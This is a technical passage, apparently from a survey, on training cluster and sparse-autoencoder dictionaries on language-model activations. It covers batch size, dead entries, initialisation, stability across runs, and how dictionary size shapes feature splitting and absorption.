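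Forgetting old batches helps a moving average follow vectors that change during training, but it also keeps the codebook entry from settling. With one independent member per batch and a decay of $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance of the entry's jitter is $0.1/1.9$, or about 5%, of the cluster's own variance. This variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of independent members per batch. *DiVeQ* (2025) similarly reports that, for images, moving averages did comparatively better with larger batches, where the averages were less noisy.

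### Why activations need shuffling

Activations from the same document resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If $n$ members of a cluster each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the average is no more precise than an average of five independent members. A batch from one French novel would pull an entry for colour words towards *rouge* and *bleu*, and an English batch would then pull it back. Entries for subjects the novel never mentions would get no members.

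*Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, keeps activations in a buffer that it refills and reshuffles at intervals, because activations from the same document are correlated. *Gemma Scope* (2024) shuffles activations in groups of about a million. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a million and finds the mixture reasonably uniform. Shuffling the whole dataset would require storing every activation on disk. Llama Scope cuts documents at 1,024 tokens, so a buffer of a million activations would hold roughly 1,000 documents of that length, and a batch of 8,192 would contain about eight tokens from each.

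### Batch size against dictionary size

Even a perfectly shuffled batch misses many entries if the dictionary is large. Suppose that all $K$ entries are equally likely to receive an activation. One activation misses a given entry with probability $1 - 1/K$, so the whole batch misses it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{B} \approx e^{-B/K}.$$

This is also the expected share of entries that get no member. The table gives the results for $K = 32{,}000$.

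| Batch size | Members per entry | Entries with no member | Average wait for a member | Entries with no member in ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.008 | 99% | 125 batches | 92% |
| 8,192 | 0.26 | 77% | 4.4 batches | 8% |
| 32,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.6 batches | Under 0.01% |
| 147,000 | 4.6 | 1% | 1 batch | Practically none |

Real entries vary in frequency, and the rarer an entry is, the more batches contain none of its members. An entry ten times rarer than average has no members in 97% of batches of 8,192.

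SAEs with many active entries mostly avoid this problem, because each activation updates $k$ entries and the exponent becomes $-Bk/K$. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 entries, 64 of them active, on batches of 8,192. If all entries were used equally, each would be active 32 times per batch on average, but with only one active entry per activation, 61% of the entries would get no members. Batch sizes that work for SAEs may be much too small for clusters.

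### Dead entries and codebook collapse

In k-means on a frozen language model, the activations stay the same throughout training. If a batch contains no activations assigned to a dictionary entry, the entry keeps its position and is updated when a later batch contains one. Small batches therefore mainly slow learning. An entry dies only if no activation, or almost none, is nearest to it.

Missing a batch is riskier when an encoder is learning at the same time, as in vector quantisation. Suppose two codes sit at 0 and 10, each surrounded by a group of encoder outputs. The encoder then shrinks its outputs, and the second group moves from 10 to 4 before any of its members appear in a batch. That group is now 4 away from the first code and 6 from the second, so both groups are assigned to the first code, which drifts towards their midpoint at 2. The second code stays at 10 and never gets another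 member. Codebook collapse is this process on a large scale, with a few codes receiving most of the outputs and most of the others going unused.

In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) identify this drift as the root cause of collapse. They prove that a k-means solution is a fixed point of the updates if the encoder is frozen, so a good initialisation is preserved until the encoder changes. They also predict that larger batches help, because more codes are then updated as the encoder changes, and their experiments on images of faces support this. By this account, the risk of collapse for language models comes from methods that train an encoder, or the model itself, along with the entries.

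SAEs have a related problem, in that entries can die, or stop activating. An entry outside the top $k$ for every activation in a batch gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, while the active entries keep adapting to reconstruct what it might have reconstructed. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were alive. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 90% of entries died without countermeasures.

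SAEs tend to have more dead entries when fewer entries are active per input. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), SAEs with 9,216 entries, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model, had 4% dead entries with 256 active, 14% with 128 and 29% with 64. A top-1 SAE, with only one active entry per input, would be at the far end of this trend.

### Replacing dead entries

The simplest remedy is to move a dead entry towards something the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a typical procedure for SAEs. It picks random activations, computes the part of each that the SAE fails to reconstruct, rescales these errors to length one, and uses each as the new direction of a dead entry. The matching encoder vector points the same way but has a tenth of the length, and its offset is zero.

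A cluster entry should be reset to an activation rather than to an error, because it has to reconstruct a whole activation on its own and an error may lie far from all the data. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) does this for a codebook of eight entries fitted to 75,264 precomputed vectors. Every 200 steps, it uses vectors from the current batch to replace any entries that have less than a hundredth of an equal share of the members. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets codes that have had few members over the last ten batches to an average of recent encoder outputs, which improved image reconstruction.

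A window of ten batches would be far too short for detecting dead entries in many language model dictionaries. With 32,000 equally common entries and batches of 256, 92% of healthy entries would appear dead, as the table shows, and resetting them would destroy good clusters. The window has to be long compared with $K/B$ batches, and even longer to avoid resetting rare entries.

The shares of dead entries reported in different papers are hard to compare because the papers define a dead entry differently. Gerasimov and colleagues count an entry as dead if it has been inactive for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on a billion tokens from Qwen3.5-9B in batches of 32,000, uses a threshold of five million tokens. An entry that is active once per million tokens on average has an 85% chance of being inactive throughout the shorter window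 and less than a 1% chance of being inactive throughout the longer one.

### Auxiliary losses and other remedies

An auxiliary loss revives dead SAE entries without moving them abruptly. It takes the reconstruction error left by the active entries and trains the highest-scoring dead entries to reconstruct it. Gao and colleagues combined this loss with initialising the encoder vectors as copies of the decoder vectors, and reduced the share of dead entries to 7% in an SAE with 16 million entries.

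Controlled comparisons from 2026 show that the loss reduces the share of dead entries. In *Explanations that Transfer*, that share fell from 29% to 0.4% with 64 active entries, and from 14% to 2% with 128. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B. In standard SAEs, 61% to 83% of entries died without the loss, and almost none died with it. Without the loss, scoring entries by cosine lowered the dead share from 78% to 28% in one layer, but only from 83% to 72% in another.

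*Size Doesn't Matter* describes a separate loss for dead entries, or an equivalent, as part of every major public recipe known to its authors. Gemma Scope is an exception. Its recipe has no such loss and relies on careful initialisation and a gradual increase of the learning rate and the sparsity penalty, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* notes.

The auxiliary loss can fail too. If a dead entry's score is negative, the ReLU sets its output to zero and blocks the gradient meant to revive it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a leaky version that lets a small signal through, and confirms on synthetic data that this restores the gradient. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead entries persisted despite the loss when there were about 15 active entries. Most of the dead entries still became active occasionally,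 which suggests that training settled into a poor local optimum.

*NSVQ* (2026) describes two common heuristics for vector quantisation. One relaxes the assignment so that more codes learn from each activation, and the other replaces inactive codes with current encoder outputs. Other methods pass all the codes through one shared transformation, so updating it moves even codes with no assigned activations. Lu and colleagues tested such a transformation and a simpler rule that pulls every unselected code towards the current encoder output, with a weaker pull on codes further away. Both kept nearly all the codes in use.

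The share of entries in use can still be misleading because, as *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out, a codebook can have no dead codes even if almost all members are assigned to one code. Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the codes' shares, is low in such cases. It equals $K$ if all $K$ codes are equally common, but is only about 1.5 if one of eight codes has 93% of the members and the others have 1% each.

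Word frequencies are very unequal, and the frequencies of good clusters should be too, so high perplexity isn't a goal in itself. In the speech recognition experiments of *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, moving averages gave a perplexity of 62 and a phoneme error rate of 10.5%. Ordinary updates with a tuned learning rate gave a higher perplexity, 151, but a worse error rate, 13.1%. Re-estimating the codes from the data gave the highest perplexity, 574, and the lowest error rate, 9.8%.

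### Where the entries start

Initialising dictionary entries at observed activations prevents many of them from ending up with no members. An entry placed on an activation is at distance zero from it, so it starts with at least one member. Entries initialised as random vectors may start with none, especially because activations share an offset from the origin. If every activation lies close to the point (100, 0) and the entries start around the origin, the entry with the largest first coordinate is nearest to nearly all the activations. Centring the activations reduces this risk.

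Shafran and colleagues made the most direct comparison of initialisations for language models. They trained mixtures of factor analyzers from three kinds of starting centroids and kept the other settings the same. They stopped training when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

| Starting centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between final centroids (mean ± standard deviation) | Fit |
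|---|---|---|---|
| K-means centroids | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 | Best |
| Random activations | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 | Worse than k-means |
| Random vectors | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 | Often poor |

Initialising centroids from random activations took slightly fewer steps than initialising them with k-means, but fitted the data less well. It also produced the most widely spread centroids, so spread alone doesn't indicate quality. Shafran and colleagues interpret the spread as uneven coverage, which makes sense if some centroids started on outliers and stayed there. Centroids initialised as random vectors ended up at very similar distances from each other. Random vectors in high-dimensional space are already spaced this way, so many of these centroids may hardly have moved.

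The step counts leave out the time needed to run k-means first. Shafran and colleagues limited that time by running k-means on 4 million of their 100 million activations, which is still 125 per cluster for the largest mixtures. They describe the differences in fit without giving figures and did not compare how interpretable the clusters were, so it's unclear how much better initialisation would matter to someone interpreting the clusters.

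### Stream order in Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning has no random starting entries, but the order of the activations has a similar effect, because the first activation to arrive in an uncovered area becomes an exemplar and never moves. To measure this effect, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from different orders of the same data at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same centre and distance threshold. For each pair of dictionaries, an algorithm matched regions one to one to maximise the cosine between their means. A region's stability is its average cosine with its matches in the other four dictionaries.

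Rumbelow also wanted to predict stability from a single dictionary. If $|C|$ is the number of members and $c$ is their coherence, the length of the average of the members after rescaling each to length one, the predictor is

$$D = \log_{10}\left(|C|\, c^2\right).$$

The formula resembles a signal-to-noise ratio. The sum of the members has length $|C|c$, while the random part of the sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{|C|}$ if the members scatter independently. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives $|C|c^2$. A region with 400 members and a coherence of 0.5 gets the same score, 2, as one with 100 members that all point the same way.

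| $p$ | Average number of regions | Stability, lowest fifth by $D$ | Stability, middle fifth | Stability, highest fifth | Rank correlation with $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 303 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The top 20% of regions by score had an average cosine of about 0.81 (36 degrees), and the bottom 20% had an average of about 0.60 (53 degrees). Even the more stable regions therefore shift noticeably when the order changes. These averages exclude regions that had no partner in a larger or smaller dictionary.

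Most of the predictor's success comes from the number of members in a region. That number alone has a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, and coherence adds only 0.03 to 0.05. In practice, the advice is mainly to distrust regions with few members. The exemplar's closeness to its region's mean does not help predict stability and is slightly negatively correlated with it.

Rumbelow explains this by imagining activations that fill an area evenly. Any of them makes a representative exemplar, but the boundaries between regions are arbitrary. K-means would have the same difficulty with activations spread evenly around a circle, because rotating all the centroids by the same angle doesn't change the error. Hue runs around a surface in this way in Llama-3.1-8B, so different runs could reasonably divide the colours at different points.

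### When to stop adding exemplars

Construction stops the first time a batch creates no new region. For the dictionaries built on general text, a batch is 16,384 activations, 128 from each of 128 texts. Rumbelow did not tune this rule or measure how waiting for more such batches would change the number of regions.

The rule can stop construction while one activation in several thousand is still uncovered. If a share $q$ of new activations would still start a region, a batch of 16,384 independent activations contains none of them with probability $e^{-16{,}384\,q}$. For $q = 1/5{,}000$, this is about 4%. But the rule applies to every batch, and the chance that at least one of twenty such batches contains none is better than even. Activations from the same text are also similar, which makes such a batch more likely.

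Shorter texts weaken the rule further because they make the batches smaller. One dictionary of programming problems was complete after 13,755 activations, fewer than in one full batch of general text. A dictionary for rare behaviour would need a longer wait or a separate test on new text.

### Seed stability of SAEs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared between two SAEs if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both paired it with the same entry, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries, and two with 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in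 an average SAE appeared in none of the others.

These figures can't show whether SAEs are more or less stable than Exemplar Partitioning. One experiment changed the starting weights and the other changed the data order. They also used different measures, an average cosine and the share of entries above a threshold. Region means are smoother than individual decoder vectors because they average over many members. In both kinds of dictionary, frequently used entries tend to be more reproducible.

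Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different starting weights on layer 7 of GPT-2. They matched entries by their decoder vectors alone, with a threshold of 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable entries did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones.

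Together, the unstable entries spanned nearly the same subspace in every SAE, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the clusters on a circle, where the circle is reproducible but its division into clusters is not.

Both studies found that TopK SAEs became less reproducible as the number of active entries rose. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share was 5% with 32 active entries and 12% with 80. The trend did not hold for JumpReLU SAEs, whose unstable share was 5% with 29 active entries and 4% with 93. These results therefore do not show that a single active entry would be the most stable choice, and no similar study seems to exist for k-means or vector quantisation on language model activations.

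### Training length

The amount of data a cluster needs can be estimated from the error in its centroid. The average of $n$ independent members has an expected squared distance from the true centroid of $1/n$ times the cluster's variance, and this adds the same amount to the expected squared error on new data. Heimersheim used one million activations for 16,384 clusters, or about 61 per cluster, so the added error is less than 2% of the variance within a typical cluster. For a cluster with five members, it is 20%. More data therefore helps rare clusters most, but this improvement barely changes the average error over all activations. The estimate assumes that the cluster boundaries are already right, and learning those may take longer.

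Results on SAEs also show diminishing returns from more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 entries, after different amounts of training on randomly chosen text. Predicting a property of a text from one entry was 75.6% accurate after 5 million tokens, 79.7% after 50 million and 80.5% after 500 million. But these SAEs had more than 1,200 active entries per token, so each entry got far more updates than a cluster entry would.

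Reproducibility improves with more training but levels off. Paulo and Belrose found that more training increased the overlap between SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features flattened out at about 8%.

Larger dictionaries need more training tokens, but fewer per entry. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens until convergence grew roughly as $K^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small, so a dictionary with four times as many entries needs about 2.3 times as many tokens, or about 57% as many per entry. They note that this can't continue indefinitely, because the signal for each entry would eventually approach zero. In Gemma Scope, the number of training tokens grew even more slowly with dictionary size, from 4 billion for 16,000 entries to 16 billion for a million.

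### Learning rates and gradual changes

Mini-batch k-means has learning-rate decay built in, since each centroid's rate is one over the number of points assigned to it so far. For SAEs, the learning rate and any decay must be chosen explicitly. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs half the rate. There is little evidence on the effect of decay. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* added learning-rate decay to some baseline SAEs, which then recovered known features much better, but it also changed the sparsity and the treatment of dead entries.

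*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a controlled test of warm-up, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it. One of its SAEs for SmolLM3-3B collapsed during training in all 12 test runs, with warm-ups of 0, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. Periodically resetting the activation thresholds of replaced entries suppressed the problem, so for this SAE the treatment of dead entries mattered more than the schedule.

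The sparsity penalty can also change during training. One method, p-annealing, gradually turns the usual penalty on the size of the coefficients into something closer to a count of active entries. Cao and colleagues' Othello comparison included standard and gated SAEs with and without p-annealing, and the gated SAE that did best used no annealing. This result covers only one task and is little evidence about whether annealing makes entries easier to interpret.

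The equivalent for clusters would be a temperature. Instead of assigning an activation only to its nearest entry, one can give entry $i$ a share proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert x - d_i \rVert_2^2 / T}.$$

When a soft assignment divides an activation between two entries at squared distances of 1 and 4, their shares are 57% and 43% at $T = 10$, and 95% and 5% at $T = 1$. As $T$ approaches zero, the method becomes k-means. A high temperature early in training gives every entry a training signal, which should prevent entries from dying, but if the temperature stays too high, all the entries move towards the overall mean. SpaDE and mixtures of factor analyzers also use soft assignments, but they learn the degree of softness instead of following a fixed schedule.

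There appear to be no controlled experiments on temperature schedules or learning-rate decay for dictionaries of clusters in language model activations, and none that vary batch size and check whether people can interpret the result. The closest experiment is a side test in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). SpaDE needed so much memory on Gemma-2-2B that its batches had to be half the size used for the other SAEs, so the researchers also tried doubling the number of training steps to compensate.

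## How dictionary size changes the clusters

A dictionary reveals no groups if it has a single entry, which reconstructs every activation as the overall mean, or one entry per activation, which reconstructs them all perfectly. The useful sizes lie somewhere in between, but reconstruction error can't identify them because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large SAE with one active entry could place entries densely throughout activation space and reconstruct everything while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting."

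### How fast the error falls

Suppose that activations fill a $d$-dimensional cube evenly. If $K$ equal cells divide the cube, each cell has a side proportional to $K^{-1/d}$. The squared distance from an activation to the centre of its cell shrinks with the square of the side, so

$$\text{error} \propto K^{-2/d}.$$

Doubling the dictionary size $K$ reduces the error by 75% when the data lie on a line, by 50% when they lie in a plane, and by only about 6% when they span 21 dimensions.

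How fast the error falls as entries are added depends on the dimension of the region the data occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. A smaller dimension allows a faster rate. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) proves that the best set of $K$ entries can achieve this faster rate when the data have low-dimensional structure. *Random projection trees for vector quantization* (2008) had already given a practical method that repeatedly splits the data, and its error also depends only on the lower dimension.

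Shafran and colleagues measured the error of their mixtures of factor analyzers at three sizes, of k-means at the same sizes, and of public SAEs. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. Errors in different rows aren't comparable, because activations differ in scale between layers and models.

| Layer | SAE | Mixture, 1K | Mixture, 8K | Mixture, 32K | k-means, 1K | k-means, 8K | k-means, 32K |
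|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

At layer 6 of Gemma, using 32 times as many k-means clusters reduced the error by 28%, from 1.530 to 1.104. If the activations were spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, this reduction would imply $1.530/1.104 = 32^{2/d}$, or $d \approx 21$. The estimates are about 28 for Gemma's layer 18 and 26 for Llama's layer 22. At Llama's layer 8, the errors are rounded, so $d$ could be anywhere from 14 to 41. If Gemma's activations had filled all 2,304 dimensions evenly, the extra clusters would have reduced the error by only 0.3%.

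With $d = 21$, halving the error takes about 1,500 times as many clusters. A dictionary of 32,000 clusters would have to grow to nearly 50 million, or about one for every two activations in the training set.

The estimate assumes that activations are spread fairly evenly within each cluster, that the dimension is the same everywhere, that k-means comes equally close to the best solution at every dictionary size, and that 1,000 clusters is already a large number. Chen, Nuzman and Jalali (2026) note in *Pairwise Distortion Distribution with Graph-Based Importance Sampling* that such dimensions are hard to estimate from real data because they are defined in the limit.

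The figure of 21 is best read as a description of how fast the error falls. It doesn't seem to be the number of directions in which a cluster varies. If it were, the best ten directions would account for at least 10/21, or 48%, of the variance within a cluster. But the mixture, which adds ten directions to each centroid, has an error only about 28% lower than that of k-means at the same size. The mixture doesn't minimise squared error directly, which may explain part of the shortfall, but real clusters probably also vary weakly in many other directions.

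The rule also fails if the activations form tight, well-separated groups. With 5,000 such groups, the error would fall steeply until $K$ reached 5,000 and then level off. Gemma's layer 6 shows no such change. The step from 1,000 to 8,000 clusters implies a dimension of 22, and the step from 8,000 to 32,000 implies 20. Three sizes are too few to rule out a bend in the error curve, but these results don't suggest a natural number of clusters.

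### More clusters or more directions

The table also shows that a mixture with 1,000 clusters and ten directions per cluster reconstructs activations at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters in all three layers where the errors are precise enough to compare. The mixture also stores fewer vectors, 11,000 instead of 32,000. For reconstruction, then, extra vectors help more when they describe the variation inside a cluster than when they split the cluster.

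Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have the lowest error in every setting, but their table contains exceptions. At Gemma's layer 18, the largest mixture has a lower error than the SAE (4.477 versus 4.595). At Llama's layer 8, every mixture and every k-means dictionary has a lower error than the SAE. 1,000 centroids are unlikely to reconstruct activations three times as accurately as a large SAE, so the SAE's figure there may come from a mismatch in how the activations were scaled. Until someone checks this, the layer 8 results are weak evidence in either direction.

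SAEs benefit more from a larger dictionary when more entries are active per activation. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations that splits the error into a part that depends on the dictionary size $K$ and a part that doesn't. With 32 active entries, the first part falls as $K^{-0.16}$ and the second is about 20% of the variance. With 512, the figures are $K^{-0.28}$ and about 16%. Extending the formula to one active entry gives only $K^{-0.02}$, but the error of k-means, which uses one entry per activation, falls as $K^{-0.09}$ on Gemma's layer 6. This suggests that the formula doesn't hold that far outside the range of the fit.

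Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active entries. A dictionary size that works for GPT-2 may therefore be too small for a larger model.

### Narrow and broad clusters

Shafran and colleagues sampled clusters from each mixture and gave GPT-5-mini 25 typical texts from each cluster. The model labelled each cluster as narrow, like the *National* cluster, or broad, like the film-genre cluster. Three people also labelled 29 of the clusters, and their labels all matched one another's and the model's.

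Larger mixtures had a higher share of narrow clusters in both language models. Gemma's clusters became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's were still broad at $K = 32{,}000$. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's by meaning, and suggest that differences in normalisation or attention may be responsible.

In larger mixtures, more of the directions within clusters separated activations by meaning rather than by form, such as capitalisation or punctuation. This makes sense if a cluster has shrunk to a single word, because its activations then differ mainly in context. However, the labels for directions are less reliable than those for clusters, because human annotators agreed only modestly on the directions.

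More clusters did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra clusters mostly split broad concepts into specific ones that still have accurate descriptions. For example, an emotions cluster might become separate clusters for happiness and surprise. Such a split wouldn't lower the steering score, because the test compares the steered text with a description written for the centroid being used, so a centroid for surprise only has to produce surprise. The result therefore shows that smaller clusters can still steer the model, but not which size best matches the concepts the model uses.

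### Why clusters multiply

Suppose that each activation is the sum of one of 10 colours, one of 2 languages and one of 3 grammatical roles, and that every combination occurs. A dictionary of directions needs $10 + 2 + 3 = 15$ entries, with three active at a time, while a clustering that separates every combination needs $10 \times 2 \times 3 = 60$ clusters. Ten independent yes-or-no features would need 10 directions or 1,024 clusters.

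A smaller clustering has to leave out some of the features. Suppose the colour, language and role parts are perpendicular, all their combinations are equally common, and they contribute 9, 4 and 1 to the total variance of 14. Suppose also that every pair of colours is the same distance apart, and that the same is true of roles. The best k-means solutions are then as follows.

| Clusters | Features separated | Remaining error |
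|---|---|---|
| 2 | Language | 10 |
| 10 | Colour | 5 |
| 20 | Colour and language | 1 |
| 60 | Colour, language and role | 0 |

Rumbelow describes a similar sequence for Exemplar Partitioning. Coarse regions group activations that share their heaviest feature, and finer regions separate them by lighter features, so the dictionary grows multiplicatively. In the k-means example, however, the first split is by language, although colour is the heavier feature, because two clusters can remove all the variance due to language but only a ninth of the variance due to colour. A distance threshold can separate the same activations in the opposite order. The squared distance is 20 between two colours and 16 between the two languages, so as the threshold rises, the regions for the two languages merge before those for different colours do.

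Neither method produces, at any dictionary size, an entry for French alone that is active alongside an entry for red. A feature that is always lighter than its companions gets separate regions only when the dictionary is fine enough to separate all the heavier features. Even then, the feature is spread over many regions, and a label based on what a region's members have in common may include only the word and not its grammatical role.

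Multiplication gives only an upper limit on how many clusters the features require. Real text contains far fewer combinations, and there can't be more clusters than activations. Even so, the number of clusters required can be much larger than the number of features.

### Pairs of colours

Rumbelow tested this on the 300 "40 (blue) red" prompts, with 50 for each ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow. The activations came from the last token at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The adjusted Rand index in the table measures how well the regions agree with a given grouping of the prompts. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance agreement.

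| $p$ | Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, the dictionary grouped the prompts exactly by final colour. With seven, it almost exactly recovered the six ordered pairs, and a separate search found a threshold that gave six regions. With more regions, the dictionary split the pairs, presumably by the number at the start, which is the only other thing that varies in the prompts.

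No setting produced regions for the colour in brackets. Rumbelow also tried 200 prompts in which yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse dictionary had two regions, for the final colours red and blue. The finer one split each of these by whether the colour in brackets was yellow, which made four regions, none of them for yellow alone.

With three colours, representing the six ordered pairs takes six clusters, and describing both positions with directions also takes six. With ten colours, there would be 90 clusters but only 20 directions. The toy example shows the order in which features separate, but it is too small to show how quickly the number of clusters can grow.

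### How much information survives

A finer dictionary should preserve more information about the text. Rumbelow measured how much using the classification tasks in SAEBench, which include predicting a person's profession, a review's sentiment and a program's language. A linear classifier predicted each text's label from the share of its tokens in each region. Rumbelow compared this with a classifier that uses the text's average activation.

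| Regions | Accuracy relative to full activations |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

Increasing the number of regions a hundredfold raised relative accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per doubling. Relative accuracy is high partly because random guessing would already reach 52% of the full classifier's 95.9% accuracy, if half the examples in each task are positive. Counting only the improvement over guessing, relative accuracy would range from roughly 62% to 80%.

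These classifiers can combine all the regions, so a concept can be scattered over hundreds of them and still be easy to predict. A classifier restricted to one region improved only from 64.1% accuracy with 203 regions to 66.1% with 5,129. A classifier using one coordinate of the raw activation reached 65.2%. Larger dictionaries therefore preserved more information in total, but their individual regions matched these labels only slightly better.

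### Regions in mathematics, code and chat

The number of regions also depends on the text. Rumbelow built dictionaries from school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and conversations with an assistant. All three used thresholds set on general text, so regions within a layer had the same radius for each kind of text.

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
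| 4 | 50 | 44 | 58 |
| 12 | 62 | 42 | 73 |
| 20 | 54 | 42 | 89 |

Chat produced the most regions in every layer, and its lead over code grew from 1.3 times to 2.1 times, perhaps because conversations vary more in meaning than programming exercises and later layers bring out that variety. At layer 12, general text produced 325 regions with the same value of $p$, so each of these datasets covers only a small part of the space.

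These counts reflect the datasets more than the domains. A collection of short exercises can't represent all code, and short texts also weaken the stopping rule. Rumbelow warns against treating the count as a measure of a domain's complexity. The count is at most an estimate of how many separate areas of activation space the model uses for that text at one threshold.

### Splitting and absorption in SAEs

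As an SAE's dictionary grows, its entries become more specific, which researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an entry for punctuation that splits into separate entries for question marks, full stops and commas. Each new entry is easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has an entry for punctuation in general, even though the language model may well use that general feature. The same paper cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of its entries represent new concepts, while the rest represent concepts similar to the old ones more sparsely.

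In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a spelling task to study a less visible problem, which they call feature absorption. Gemma-2-2B had to name a word's first letter. They found a harmless case of splitting, with one entry for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. They also found a case of absorption, in which an entry responded to most words starting with S but not to *short*. A separate entry for *short* was active instead, and it carried the information about the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that entry, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

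The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for *short* is their sum. Two separate entries need a coefficient of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the activation exactly with a coefficient of 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers its penalty by 0.59 when it uses the combined entry for *short* and keeps the "starts with S" entry for other words that start with S. In a toy experiment with four features, the SAE learned this arrangement when one feature appeared only with another, and learned all four features correctly when they were independent.

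Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active entries. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), puts the highest average rates at about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues believe their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general entry is completely inactive and one specific entry dominates.

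Absorption makes an SAE behave more like a clustering. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". The entries for *short* and for other words starting with S are then mutually exclusive, just as *short* leaves the "starts with S" cluster when it gets its own. Readers know that each activation belongs to only one cluster, but they may assume that an SAE entry labelled "starts with S" detects all such words.

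A small SAE has too few entries for its features, so it merges those that tend to occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* traces this merging to the reconstruction error and finds that it gets stronger as the dictionary shrinks. Splitting and absorption come from optimizing for sparse codes, so no single dictionary size avoids merging, splitting and absorption.

### The number of active entries

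A similar trade-off applies to the number of active entries. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. SAEs with 11 active entries recovered the features. With only 5, the entries mixed features that tended to occur together and included negative amounts of features that tended not to.

With 5 active entries, the trained SAE's mixtures reconstructed the activations with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the correct features. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Training that started with too few active entries didn't fully recover when the number was later increased to 11, but training that started with too many did.

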